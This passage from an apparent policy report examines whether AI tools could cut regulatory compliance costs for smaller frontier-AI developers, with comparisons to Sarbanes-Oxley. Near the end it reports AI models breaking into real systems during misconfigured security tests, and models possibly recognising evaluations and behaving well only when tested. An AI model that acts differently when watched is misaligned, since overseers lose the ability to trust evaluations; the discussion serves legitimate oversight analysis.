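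Few firms have that experience. State Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor, told reporters that small boutique firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required audits, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed them until 2030 to let a "nascent industry" of auditors grow. An automatability trigger would similarly delay requirements until the software was ready. The final version of SB 53 dropped the audit requirement.

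Large developers in New York and Illinois also pay for their own regulators, each a "pro rata" share. It is unclear from the clauses whether the shares depend on revenue or on the number of firms. If running the regulator costs $2 million a year and five developers split it equally, each pays $400,000, and if only two are left, each pays $1 million. A developer can't avoid this fee by automating compliance. The fee may rise at first because New York is still building its office, which made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Large developers have to register with the office by January 1, 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

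In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk criteria, which can happen before training ends. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack, as Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI* sets out. Much of that security work is a substantive cost.

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, in which case the Commission will mainly check that they follow it, or demonstrate compliance in their own way, according to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*. EU officials said that the code could lower administrative costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Mistral, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to follow it and that Meta declined. Mistral's decision suggests that at least one challenger found the code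 bearable, or cheaper than designing its own approach.

### Published cost estimates

California's fiscal analysis covers only the government's costs. The state's justice department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. Neither the analysis, the New York bill nor the Illinois Act gives a figure for what developers would spend. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, so there are no invoices to estimate a price from.

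When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent of the system's value. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit. The estimate does not apply to general-purpose models, because lawmakers added separate duties for them after the proposal.

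The Commission's method would also have been a poor guide to how compliance costs affect competition. Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022), a consultancy's critique, explains that the impact assessment calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the whole AI market, without separating companies that make AI from those that use it. If every firm's cost is the same percentage of its business, the method assumes that small firms have no disadvantage. Intellera instead modelled a single company with 150 employees, €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million for AI research and development. A fixed cost of €100,000 would take about 3 per cent of that company's research budget.

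The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant to frontier developers. It estimated the total investment in individual general-purpose models and the cost of compliance as a percentage of that investment. This is the right kind of comparison, but it used 2023 investment levels and a draft article that the final Act replaced.

Other estimates come from chatbots, also without invoices to base them on. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours that two rules would take, one of them a federal reporting rule. The article describes compliance cost estimates in general as "notoriously unreliable". *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four language models and arrived at $2 million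 to $6 million per firm over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year, for a bill about automated decisions in ordinary businesses.

Without a measured figure for what a large developer spends on compliance, we assume $20 million a year. At the California justice department's rate of about $250,000 per position, that would pay for 80 people. AI companies pay more than state governments, and the audit would cost extra, but the estimate is probably generous for laws that mostly require documents.

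### Compliance as a share of a developer's budget

Training costs have grown much faster than developers' compliance departments. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, put the most expensive training runs at the time at over $100 million. Investment in frontier training had been doubling every nine months, a pace that would bring the first billion-dollar run by 2027. The state laws also cover less expensive runs, starting at 10²⁶ operations. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars for a run of that size in 2025.

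Besides a single training run, developers pay for experiments, failed runs and serving their customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips. At a deliberately low assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $15 billion a year. xAI's 600,000 or more would cost at least $5 billion. A compliance bill of $20 million would add 0.13 per cent to OpenAI's computing costs and at most 0.4 per cent to xAI's.

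Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for frontier models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training is a large fixed cost and serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost keeps falling as a developer grows. They also cited scarce talent, data and computing power as barriers to entry. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. These cost advantages and barriers would remain even if compliance were free.

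The table shows what happens if a developer spends $20 million a year on compliance and software then halves the cost.

| Annual budget | Share spent on compliance | Share after halving | Increase in money for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 20% | 10% | 12.5% |
| $1bn | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| $10bn | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The tool leaves the smallest developer with $90 million instead of $80 million to spend on computing and staff. But if the cost of staying at the frontier doubles every nine months, the extra 12.5 per cent keeps it there only about six weeks longer. The developer with $1 billion gains four days, and the one with $10 billion gains less than half a day. The largest developer still has 111 times as much left to spend as the smallest, compared with 125 times without the tool.

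Assuming that the tool would halve the total cost of compliance is also optimistic. If $10 million of the $20 million goes to audits, regulators' fees and security work that software can't do, the tool would have to eliminate the entire cost of paperwork to halve the total.

The top row also overstates the cost of compliance. A company with a total budget of $100 million could barely afford one training run at the American threshold and would probably have less than $500 million in revenue. The three state laws would therefore require only a short release report and occasional incident reports, which cost far less than $20 million. Most developers that face the full duties are in the lower rows, where halving the cost changes little.

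### Delays that software cannot shorten

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require licensing. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes these events and treats the result as licensing in practice.

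No compliance tool would have kept Anthropic's models on the market for those 19 days. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from its two best models. Losing them for 19 days would cost it up to $520 million in sales, or 26 times the $20 million compliance bill. The real loss would be smaller, because many customers would switch to its older models.

A challenger with only one model has no alternative to offer customers while that model is unavailable. If it spends $100 million a year, it would spend about $5 million during a 19-day withdrawal and $8 million during a 30-day wait, while earning nothing. Either amount would offset much of the $10 million that the software saved. But the government has so far focused on the most capable models, so most challengers may never have to wait.

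Compliance software can also only check compliance with a rule it has been given. As of early November 2026, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without a published procedure, engineers have nothing to turn into code and AI agents have nothing to read. A developer whose staff know the officials can more easily find out what those officials want.

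Established firms have a similar advantage where regulators approve products one by one. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration, argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that larger and older companies can get faster approvals even from a regulator that isn't trying to favour them, because it has seen more of their work and is less uncertain about it. If frontier AI models needed formal approval, a challenger submitting its first model would have no track record with the regulator, however well its software filled in the application.

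Regulation can also delay the first company to develop a new kind of product. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk medical device spent 34 per cent longer in approval, or about seven months more, than the companies that followed. Approval times fell when the regulator published clear guidelines. In AI, the leading developers usually reach a new capability first, so they would face most of the delay and challengers would benefit from the guidelines. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, so the delay may have deterred some of them.

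*Certified Safe* describes a full approval system in which the regulator would authorise training before it started, agree with the developer on the requirements for release while training was under way, and review the safety experiments afterwards. An agent could prepare the papers for each step within hours, but the developer would still have to wait for the regulator. Lawmakers can also extend the regulator's deadlines. A 1938 law gave the US drug regulator 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962.

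### Whether the thresholds already spare small firms

Supporters of the state laws respond to worries about competition by saying that small companies are exempt. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the sponsors of SB 53 claimed the bill would place no burden on them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) found that neither California's law nor the original version of New York's was meant for small developers.

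The state laws impose only light duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so compliance software would save them almost nothing. Companies just above that threshold could gain, because a $20 million compliance bill is 4 per cent of $500 million in revenue, compared with 0.04 per cent of $50 billion. A smaller frontier developer might notice the difference, although 4 per cent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether it survives.

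The threshold could still do harm if companies avoided growing past it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports the worry that it creates a cliff, so that some developers will stay just under 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. (Small public companies faced a comparable choice under an exemption from part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.)

The $500 million revenue threshold probably gives a developer little reason to limit its sales unless it has almost stopped growing. Suppose that crossing the threshold costs $20 million a year and that the developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. It would need another $67 million in sales to cover the cost, so it might prefer $499 million in revenue to anything between $500 million and $567 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range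 in about two months. If software halves the cost, the range shrinks to $33 million and the company passes through it in about one month. Splitting the company in two wouldn't avoid the threshold, because the laws add up the revenue of affiliates under common control.

The incentive to stay below the computing threshold is stronger, mostly for companies that aren't small. A retailer or bank with billions in revenue takes on the full duties once it trains one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the run costs $80 million and compliance costs $20 million a year, the company can save that $20 million a year by stopping at nine-tenths of the threshold, probably with little loss of quality. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would avoid only the short reports, so it has much less reason to stop. Because methods of estimating computing differ, a company close to the threshold also has some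 room to choose its estimate.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, the run that cost $80 million costs $40 million, and more challengers can afford to become frontier developers. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, to keep the large-developer category for "well-resourced" companies. But it can only recommend changes, and the legislature has noted that smaller companies' models might need additional legislation.

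New York's change from measuring computing to measuring revenue is generous to challengers, since most of them have investors long before they have much revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing owes only the light duties, even if it trains the most capable model, while a less capable competitor with $600 million in sales has to meet the full set of duties.

The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and has no revenue test. A training run of that size should cost about a tenth as much as one of 10²⁶, or roughly $8 million at 2025 prices. If a challenger spent $2 million a year complying with the European rules, that would be a quarter of the cost of the run. Software that halved the compliance bill would save $1 million a year, or an eighth of the cost of another run. Those savings could matter to a company like Mistral, but it would still need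 roughly ten times as much computing to reach the American threshold.

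## Forecasts and tests of how much compliance work AI can do

Ohm expects AI to do much more than halve the cost of compliance. He predicts that it will bring the cost "so close to zero" that lawmakers can stop worrying about it, and he gets there in five steps:

1. Most compliance work is legal work.
2. It is the simpler sort of legal work, closer to checking a routine contract than to advising on strategy.
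3. AI can already do a good deal of legal work, and it keeps improving.
4. AI will therefore take over compliance even more readily than other legal work, and the cost will fall towards zero.
5. Cheap consultancies will sell the service to everyone, so start-ups will gain along with the giants.

The first step fits a bank or a retailer better than a frontier developer. At a frontier developer, engineers and risk analysts decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or whether its weights are safe from theft, and lawyers mostly write up their conclusions. For the second step, Ohm points to American law schools, where a compliance degree usually takes one year instead of three and doesn't prepare students for the bar exam.

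His evidence for the third step is that language models have passed the bar exam, and that law students in randomised experiments worked faster with AI tools and did better on most tasks. But those students were still doing the work themselves. Suppose a document takes a lawyer 25 hours at $400 an hour, or $10,000. If AI drafts it for $10 and the lawyer spends two hours checking it, the cost falls by 92 per cent, to $810. Nearly all of that is the lawyer's time, so a better model can't reduce the cost much further until the firm trusts it enough to skip the check.

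Ohm tests his thesis against the EU's AI Act, which is as long as a novel. He reckons that teams of lawyers would need weeks to organise its requirements, while a language model can summarise the Act in seconds. Companies must keep dozens of categories of information about high-risk systems, such as their purpose, design and training data, and AI can compile much of it. He concludes that AI can automate every obligation in the Act "partially or entirely". He expects cybersecurity, one of the partial cases, to need human experts for now.

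He also counts only paperwork as a burden, which helps his case. Under his definition, a ban on facial recognition does not itself create a compliance burden for a police force that has to dismantle its system and find other ways to investigate crimes. His other exceptions include vague rules and the cost of running the AI agents.

A German copyright case gives Ohm his most concrete example. Copyright owners sued LAION, a non-profit whose list of billions of image addresses developers have used to train AI. European law lets owners opt out of some kinds of data mining if they do so in a "machine readable" way. The Hamburg court held that ordinary terms of service could count, because language models can now read them. Ohm takes this as proof that AI can do the compliance work. It also made the work harder: a company that used to look only for a standard opt-out file now has to run a language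 model over every site's terms. (Cheaper compliance may lead lawmakers to ask for more, and apparently judges too.)

Ohm has little evidence for the fifth step, the one that matters most for small firms. His example of a company automating its own compliance work is Meta, which reportedly planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. To readers who think AI is too error-prone for compliance work, he replies that if it can't manage simple paperwork, governments should regulate it. That may be right, but compliance would then remain expensive for small firms.

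### Rules that arrive before the tools

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on AI regulation, accept much of Ohm's forecast. But they expect more of the compliance cost to remain than he does, and they worry about the years before the tools are ready.

They think AI could take over some quite technical work, such as explaining how a model reaches its decisions or training a model to behave well using feedback from other models. Human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, would remain, as would guarding buildings and waiting out mandatory delays. Rules may require human testers because people can come up with attacks that nobody has thought to automate.

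Compliance software can arrive too late to help a challenger. Suppose a law requires paperwork that costs $10 million a year from 2027, and software that does the work for $1 million goes on sale in 2029. A challenger with $15 million to spare runs out of money in the middle of 2028. The software then helps only the companies that could afford to wait for it, which now have one fewer competitor.

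Lawmakers can postpone a rule to a fixed date, as Illinois did with its audits. But as O'Keefe and Frazier point out in Lawfare, nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so any date may be too early or too late. Their automatability trigger would instead start the rule when software that can automate compliance becomes available.

### How an automatability trigger would work

The paper's example is a hypothetical law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and would either raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 per cent or halve the cost of doing so. Experts now test models for these effects largely by hand, which a large firm can manage but a small one may not.

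The law would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that a tool existed that:

- can decide whether a model falls under the law;
- wrongly flags at most 1 per cent of harmless models and misses at most 1 per cent of dangerous ones;
- is available to every covered firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

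The trigger is meant to keep the cost of compliance low for every firm the law covers, while the revenue thresholds in the state laws help only small firms.

The error limits look strict, but they allow more false alarms than one might expect. Suppose developers submit 200 models, 2 of which are dangerous, and the tool only just meets the limits. On average it would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
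|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Harmless models | 1.98 | 196.02 | 198 |

About half of the flagged models are false alarms, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. The evaluations cost at most $2 million in total, but someone then has to determine which flagged models are dangerous. If experts need three months and $500,000 to clear a harmless model, its developer pays fifty times the capped price of an evaluation. A large developer can sell its other models during those months, while a challenger whose whole business is publishing the weights of one model has to wait.

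Showing that a tool meets the limits would also be hard. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 of them without a miss. Fewer than 300 such models probably exist. Testers could make hundreds of variants of one model, but a tool that catches them all may still miss a model built differently.

The secretary would therefore have a lot of discretion. O'Keefe and Frazier admit in Lawfare that the clause doesn't require the secretary to decide, so a government opposed to regulation could delay the decision for years. They suggest that lawmakers could add that requirement.

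The clause checks the price only once, which seems a more serious problem for competition. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* says that firms would always pay less than the chosen limit. But the clause as drafted would let a vendor charge $10,000 until the law took effect and $100,000 afterwards. Lawmakers could suspend the law whenever the price rose above the limit, but a sole vendor could then trigger a suspension by raising its price.

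A trigger also changes the incentives to build the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to encourage development, since vendors would know that customers were waiting. That holds for an independent vendor, but a frontier developer that would fall under the law has the opposite incentive, because the law can't take effect until somebody sells the tool. Frontier developers may also be best able to build it.

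AI may also become dangerous before it can automate compliance. The paper argues that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably too weak to be very dangerous, but it limits this claim to risks that grow with general ability. A model could still become dangerous in one narrow field, such as biology, while the software for detecting that danger still missed one dangerous model in ten.

### Safe harbours for approved tools

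Once regulators can identify a good compliance tool, they can reward firms for using it. The mildest reward in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* is fewer inspections. A stronger one is a presumption that the firm obeyed the law, which the regulator can rebut with evidence. The strongest treats proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, so nobody can sue the firm for negligence. Firms that gave the tool false or incomplete information would lose the protection.

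These safe harbours could help a challenger more than lower paperwork costs do. A small company can't easily predict how a regulator will judge its own procedures, and one lawsuit could put it out of business. An approved tool would give it the same legal protection as a developer with a large legal team.

However, the stronger versions weaken the incentive to prevent harm. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor does less to prevent harm when it is less likely to face a penalty. Conclusive proof of reasonable care would remove one such penalty, so the developer would lose less from any dangerous behaviour that the tool did not detect.

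Approval can also create a monopoly. If only one tool qualifies, every firm that wants the protection has to buy it, including firms that could do the work more cheaply themselves. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a market with few vendors could keep prices high and "concentrate its benefits among the firms with deeper pockets". They suggest offering the safe harbour only when several vendors qualify. This would help, but two vendors don't always compete hard, and an approved tool from a frontier developer might work best with that developer's own models.

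### Tests on the EU AI Act

These proposals assume that someone can measure how well AI does compliance work. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the first open test of whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act. It cites estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, which is a noticeable expense for a small downstream developer but negligible for a company that trains frontier models.

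Real compliance documents are mostly confidential, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems used for exam proctoring, hiring, credit scoring and similar tasks. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations. Each excerpt covered one article of the Act, on a subject such as risk management, record keeping or human oversight. Ten AI models and three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably breaks the rule) to 5 (very probably complies).

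Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the human raters. Its rating was within one point of their median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, while the weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.62. These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

o3 mini's mistakes were mostly in one direction. It gave a higher rating than the human median for 54 per cent of the excerpts and a lower one for 2 per cent, so a firm that relied on it would often believe it was complying when lawyers thought otherwise. The researchers tried telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical. This made it less lenient but worse on their other measures.

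The human ratings were not very consistent either. One excerpt about credit scoring got a 1 from one rater and 5s from the other two. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.65 on a similar scale, which Marino and colleagues call too low for strong conclusions. Matching the median of three people is easier than matching any one of them, so this doesn't show that Gemini is better than a lawyer. A trigger that requires error rates of 1 per cent makes little sense for a question like this, because experts don't agree on what counts as an error.

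The test also assumed that every document was accurate. A model that reads only a company's documents can't verify that the company did what they describe, and the researchers warn that developers could learn to write whatever gets a good assessment from the model. Benchmark suites such as COMPL-AI, by Guldimann and colleagues, instead test the AI system itself.

A more recent test required legal answers instead of ratings. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a contest with 110 questions about the AI Act. The researchers invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals to enter their specialised assistants, and five agreed. For comparison, they also ran three general-purpose systems, two of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An AI model graded the answers against expert-written checklists, and a human reviewer agreed with all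 50 sampled gradings.

The table shows the share of questions on which an assistant got every checklist point right, first when it simply answered and then after a long conversation and a complaint that its answer might be made up. The last column shows the share of expected legal references that it cited exactly when it simply answered.

| Assistant | Fully right, simple question | Fully right, after a challenge | Exact references |
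|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| General model with built-in search | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

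Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems on the overall score, which also counts factors such as speed and brevity. They scored higher mainly because their answers were shorter and their references more precise. They were no better at getting the law right than GPT-5.5 with a basic tool that looked up five relevant excerpts, and that system answered in about seven seconds.

This is good evidence for Ohm's fifth step, at least for legal questions. A start-up can get the best answers in the contest by renting a general model and connecting it to the text of the law, without a large developer's engineers or an expensive specialist product. Paying for a specialist product may even get it worse answers, since three of the five entries did worse than GPT-5.5. The vendors that declined the invitation might have done worse still.

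But the start-up can't yet skip the lawyer's check. If a project raises 20 questions and an assistant has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one fully right, its chance of getting all 20 right is about 12 per cent if its mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because the assistants tended to fail on the same questions. For the same reason, asking a second assistant may not help much.

In one of the hardest questions, a contractor that runs a region's gas supply licenses an AI system, adapts it with local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor then has duties as both the system's provider and its user. The answers failed on this point in 39 of 48 gradings. Pharos Labs, the overall winner, listed the provider's duties but left out the user's. A small downstream developer in that position could miss a whole set of duties. Some other common failures were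 less serious, such as answering "not necessarily" where the examiners wanted a plain "no".

The contest's questions used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, but an amendment with new deadlines came into force on 27 July, while Virgolin and colleagues were still testing. A compliance assistant in daily use would have had to change some of its answers that day.

Both tests deal largely with high-risk systems, so they matter most to downstream developers, though the contest included a question about when a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. For a frontier developer, answering that question is easier than the next task, which is assessing how dangerous its model is.

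### Judging risk at the frontier

AI can already do one part of that job on a scale people couldn't match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. A first scan narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 working years.

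The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four, an incident from January. Anthropic's staff found that set in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models. Software had made the search cheap, but Anthropic discovered the gap only because an outside organisation was going to look at the files.

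Choosing what to do about a risk takes a different kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers had judged confidently and scored at least two points apart out of five.

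The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including those of some models that were among the best at general computer tasks. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking is unreliable. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that compared proposals written for different research questions.

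The researchers also found this difficult. By the same kind of estimate, they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and filtering. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal.

Baig and colleagues tested research judgement, so their result is relevant to how a developer decides which dangers to test for and which safeguards to promise in its safety framework, but not to whether AI can fill in a transparency report. An established developer has experienced researchers to make those safety decisions. A challenger with only a few can't yet rely on a model to make equally good ones, although it can copy much of what its competitors have published.

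Experts can also disagree with a developer's finished risk assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers hadn't intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

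The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed. A tool that checked only the public version could not have reached that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR had much more access to internal data than before. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Policy-as-code can enforce such a threshold once someone has decided whether a model has crossed it, and here that decision was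 in dispute.

Such disputes can take several rounds. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, which a test with a single question and answer leaves out.

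AI already takes part in these reviews. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss, but outsiders have good reason not to rely on a developer's model to judge whether that developer's models are safe.

The same report lists another limitation that more computing can't easily fix: models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, an automated evaluation can wrongly pass it no matter how many times it is run. The release system would then approve the model because its report is valid and signed. Somebody has to design tests that the model doesn't recognise, and keep changing them as models improve.

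A challenger may therefore save most of its paperwork costs and still face a large bill for expert judgement. Suppose a developer spends $9 million a year on documents and $1 million on outside reviewers. If AI cuts the cost of the documents to $0.5 million, the total falls by 85 per cent to $1.5 million, and two-thirds of that goes to the reviewers. The amount of review depends on how capable and complicated a model is, and hardly at all on its revenue, so a challenger with one frontier model would need about as much review for it as a company with a hundred times the revenue.

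## Sarbanes-Oxley: compliance costs and small public companies

Large public companies in the United States have had to pay outside experts to check their internal procedures since 2004. This requirement comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Small companies complained about the cost early on, and economists have studied these companies closely. Nearly all of that research measures the effect of the rule itself, but one study looked at companies that installed compliance software.

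### Section 404 and its exemption

The expensive part of the act is Section 404. Under 404(a), a company's managers must assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are routines that prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as a rule that whoever enters a supplier's invoice can't also approve the payment. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must test the controls and sign an opinion on them. This is an attestation, like the one Illinois will require from large frontier developers.

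Every public company has to do the managers' assessment, but many don't need the auditor's attestation. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the office that audits the US government for Congress, lists the companies that were exempt in June 2025:

- companies with a public float below $75 million (the public float is the value of the shares that outside investors hold);
- companies with a float of $75 million to $700 million and less than $100 million in annual revenue;
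- "emerging growth companies", which are recently listed companies with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue, for up to five years.

The $75 million exemption began as extra time to comply, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave companies below that line and then kept extending. In 2006 an SEC advisory committee proposed sparing many small companies "unless and until" someone developed a suitable way to assess their controls. This proposal was close to an automatability trigger, except that it depended on a cheaper method rather than on software. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), it would have relieved up to 70 per cent of public companies, which made up 6 per cent of the stock market's value. The report also warned that small companies might put off preparing while the question stayed open. In 2010 Congress made the exemption from attestation permanent,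 so nobody had to decide whether a cheaper method was good enough.

### What companies of different sizes pay

For its 2006 report, GAO compared audit fees with revenue. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, a research summary from the think tank RAND, reproduce the medians. Here they are in dollars per $100 of revenue:

| Total value of the company's shares | 2003 | 2004, no report on controls | 2004, with report on controls |
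|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75m | $0.64 | $0.79 | $1.14 |
| $75m to $250m | $0.29 | $0.35 | $0.56 |
| $250m to $500m | $0.18 | $0.26 | $0.40 |
| $500m to $700m | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| $700m to $1bn | $0.13 | $0.12 | $0.25 |
| Over $1bn | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.13 |

At these rates, a company with $20 million in revenue would pay its auditor $228,000, and one with $5 billion would pay $6.5 million. Per dollar of revenue, the smallest companies paid almost nine times as much as the largest, but the ratio was about the same in 2003, before Section 404 took effect. The rule raised fees by roughly the same proportion for both groups, which widened the existing gap in fees as a share of revenue.

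The $1.14 figure also comes from an unusual group of companies. Their shares were worth less than $75 million in total, so their public float was also below $75 million and they should have been exempt. They presumably reported either because they had lost value since the date that determined their status or because they had volunteered.

Audit fees don't include the work that companies do themselves. Many companies documented their controls for the first time in 2004, although a 1977 law had already required most of them to have such controls, as GAO noted in 2006. Part of the first-year cost was therefore for work they should have done earlier.

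Losing the exemption now seems to cost less than it once did. Research that GAO reviewed in 2025 found that between 2004 and 2007, companies' audit fees rose by more than 50 per cent in the year they first needed an attestation, compared with about 8 per cent at companies that had needed one all along. In GAO's own sample of 98 companies that lost the exemption between 2020 and 2022, the median rise was $219,000, or 13 per cent. Software can't explain all of the difference, because regulators cut the required audit procedures in 2007. The later companies may also have been larger, in which case the same extra work would add a smaller percentage to their fees.

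GAO then followed 96 of those companies from 2019 to 2023, controlling for revenue because growing companies pay higher fees anyway. It found that fees were 19 per cent higher without the exemption. Every company in the sample changed status, so this figure compares the same companies before and after the change, although GAO presents it as a gap between exempt and non-exempt companies.

The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which GAO points out. Auditors don't list the attestation fee separately, so GAO could only use total fees. A company usually loses the exemption because it has grown, and growth can complicate an audit in ways that revenue doesn't capture. The 13 per cent may also be too low, because some companies pay for a trial run the year before they lose the exemption, and fees in the sample rose by a median of $80,000 that year. GAO also warns against applying the results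 to public companies in general.

Companies' internal compliance costs look more like a fixed cost than their audit fees do. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on this work, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. A company several times larger than another may therefore spend less than twice as much.

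### Companies near the $75 million line

Exempt companies are smaller than those that must comply, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of size. In 2010 the economist Peter Iliev avoided this problem by studying 301 companies near the $75 million threshold. A company with a float of $76 million should be much like one with $74 million, except that only the first has to comply.

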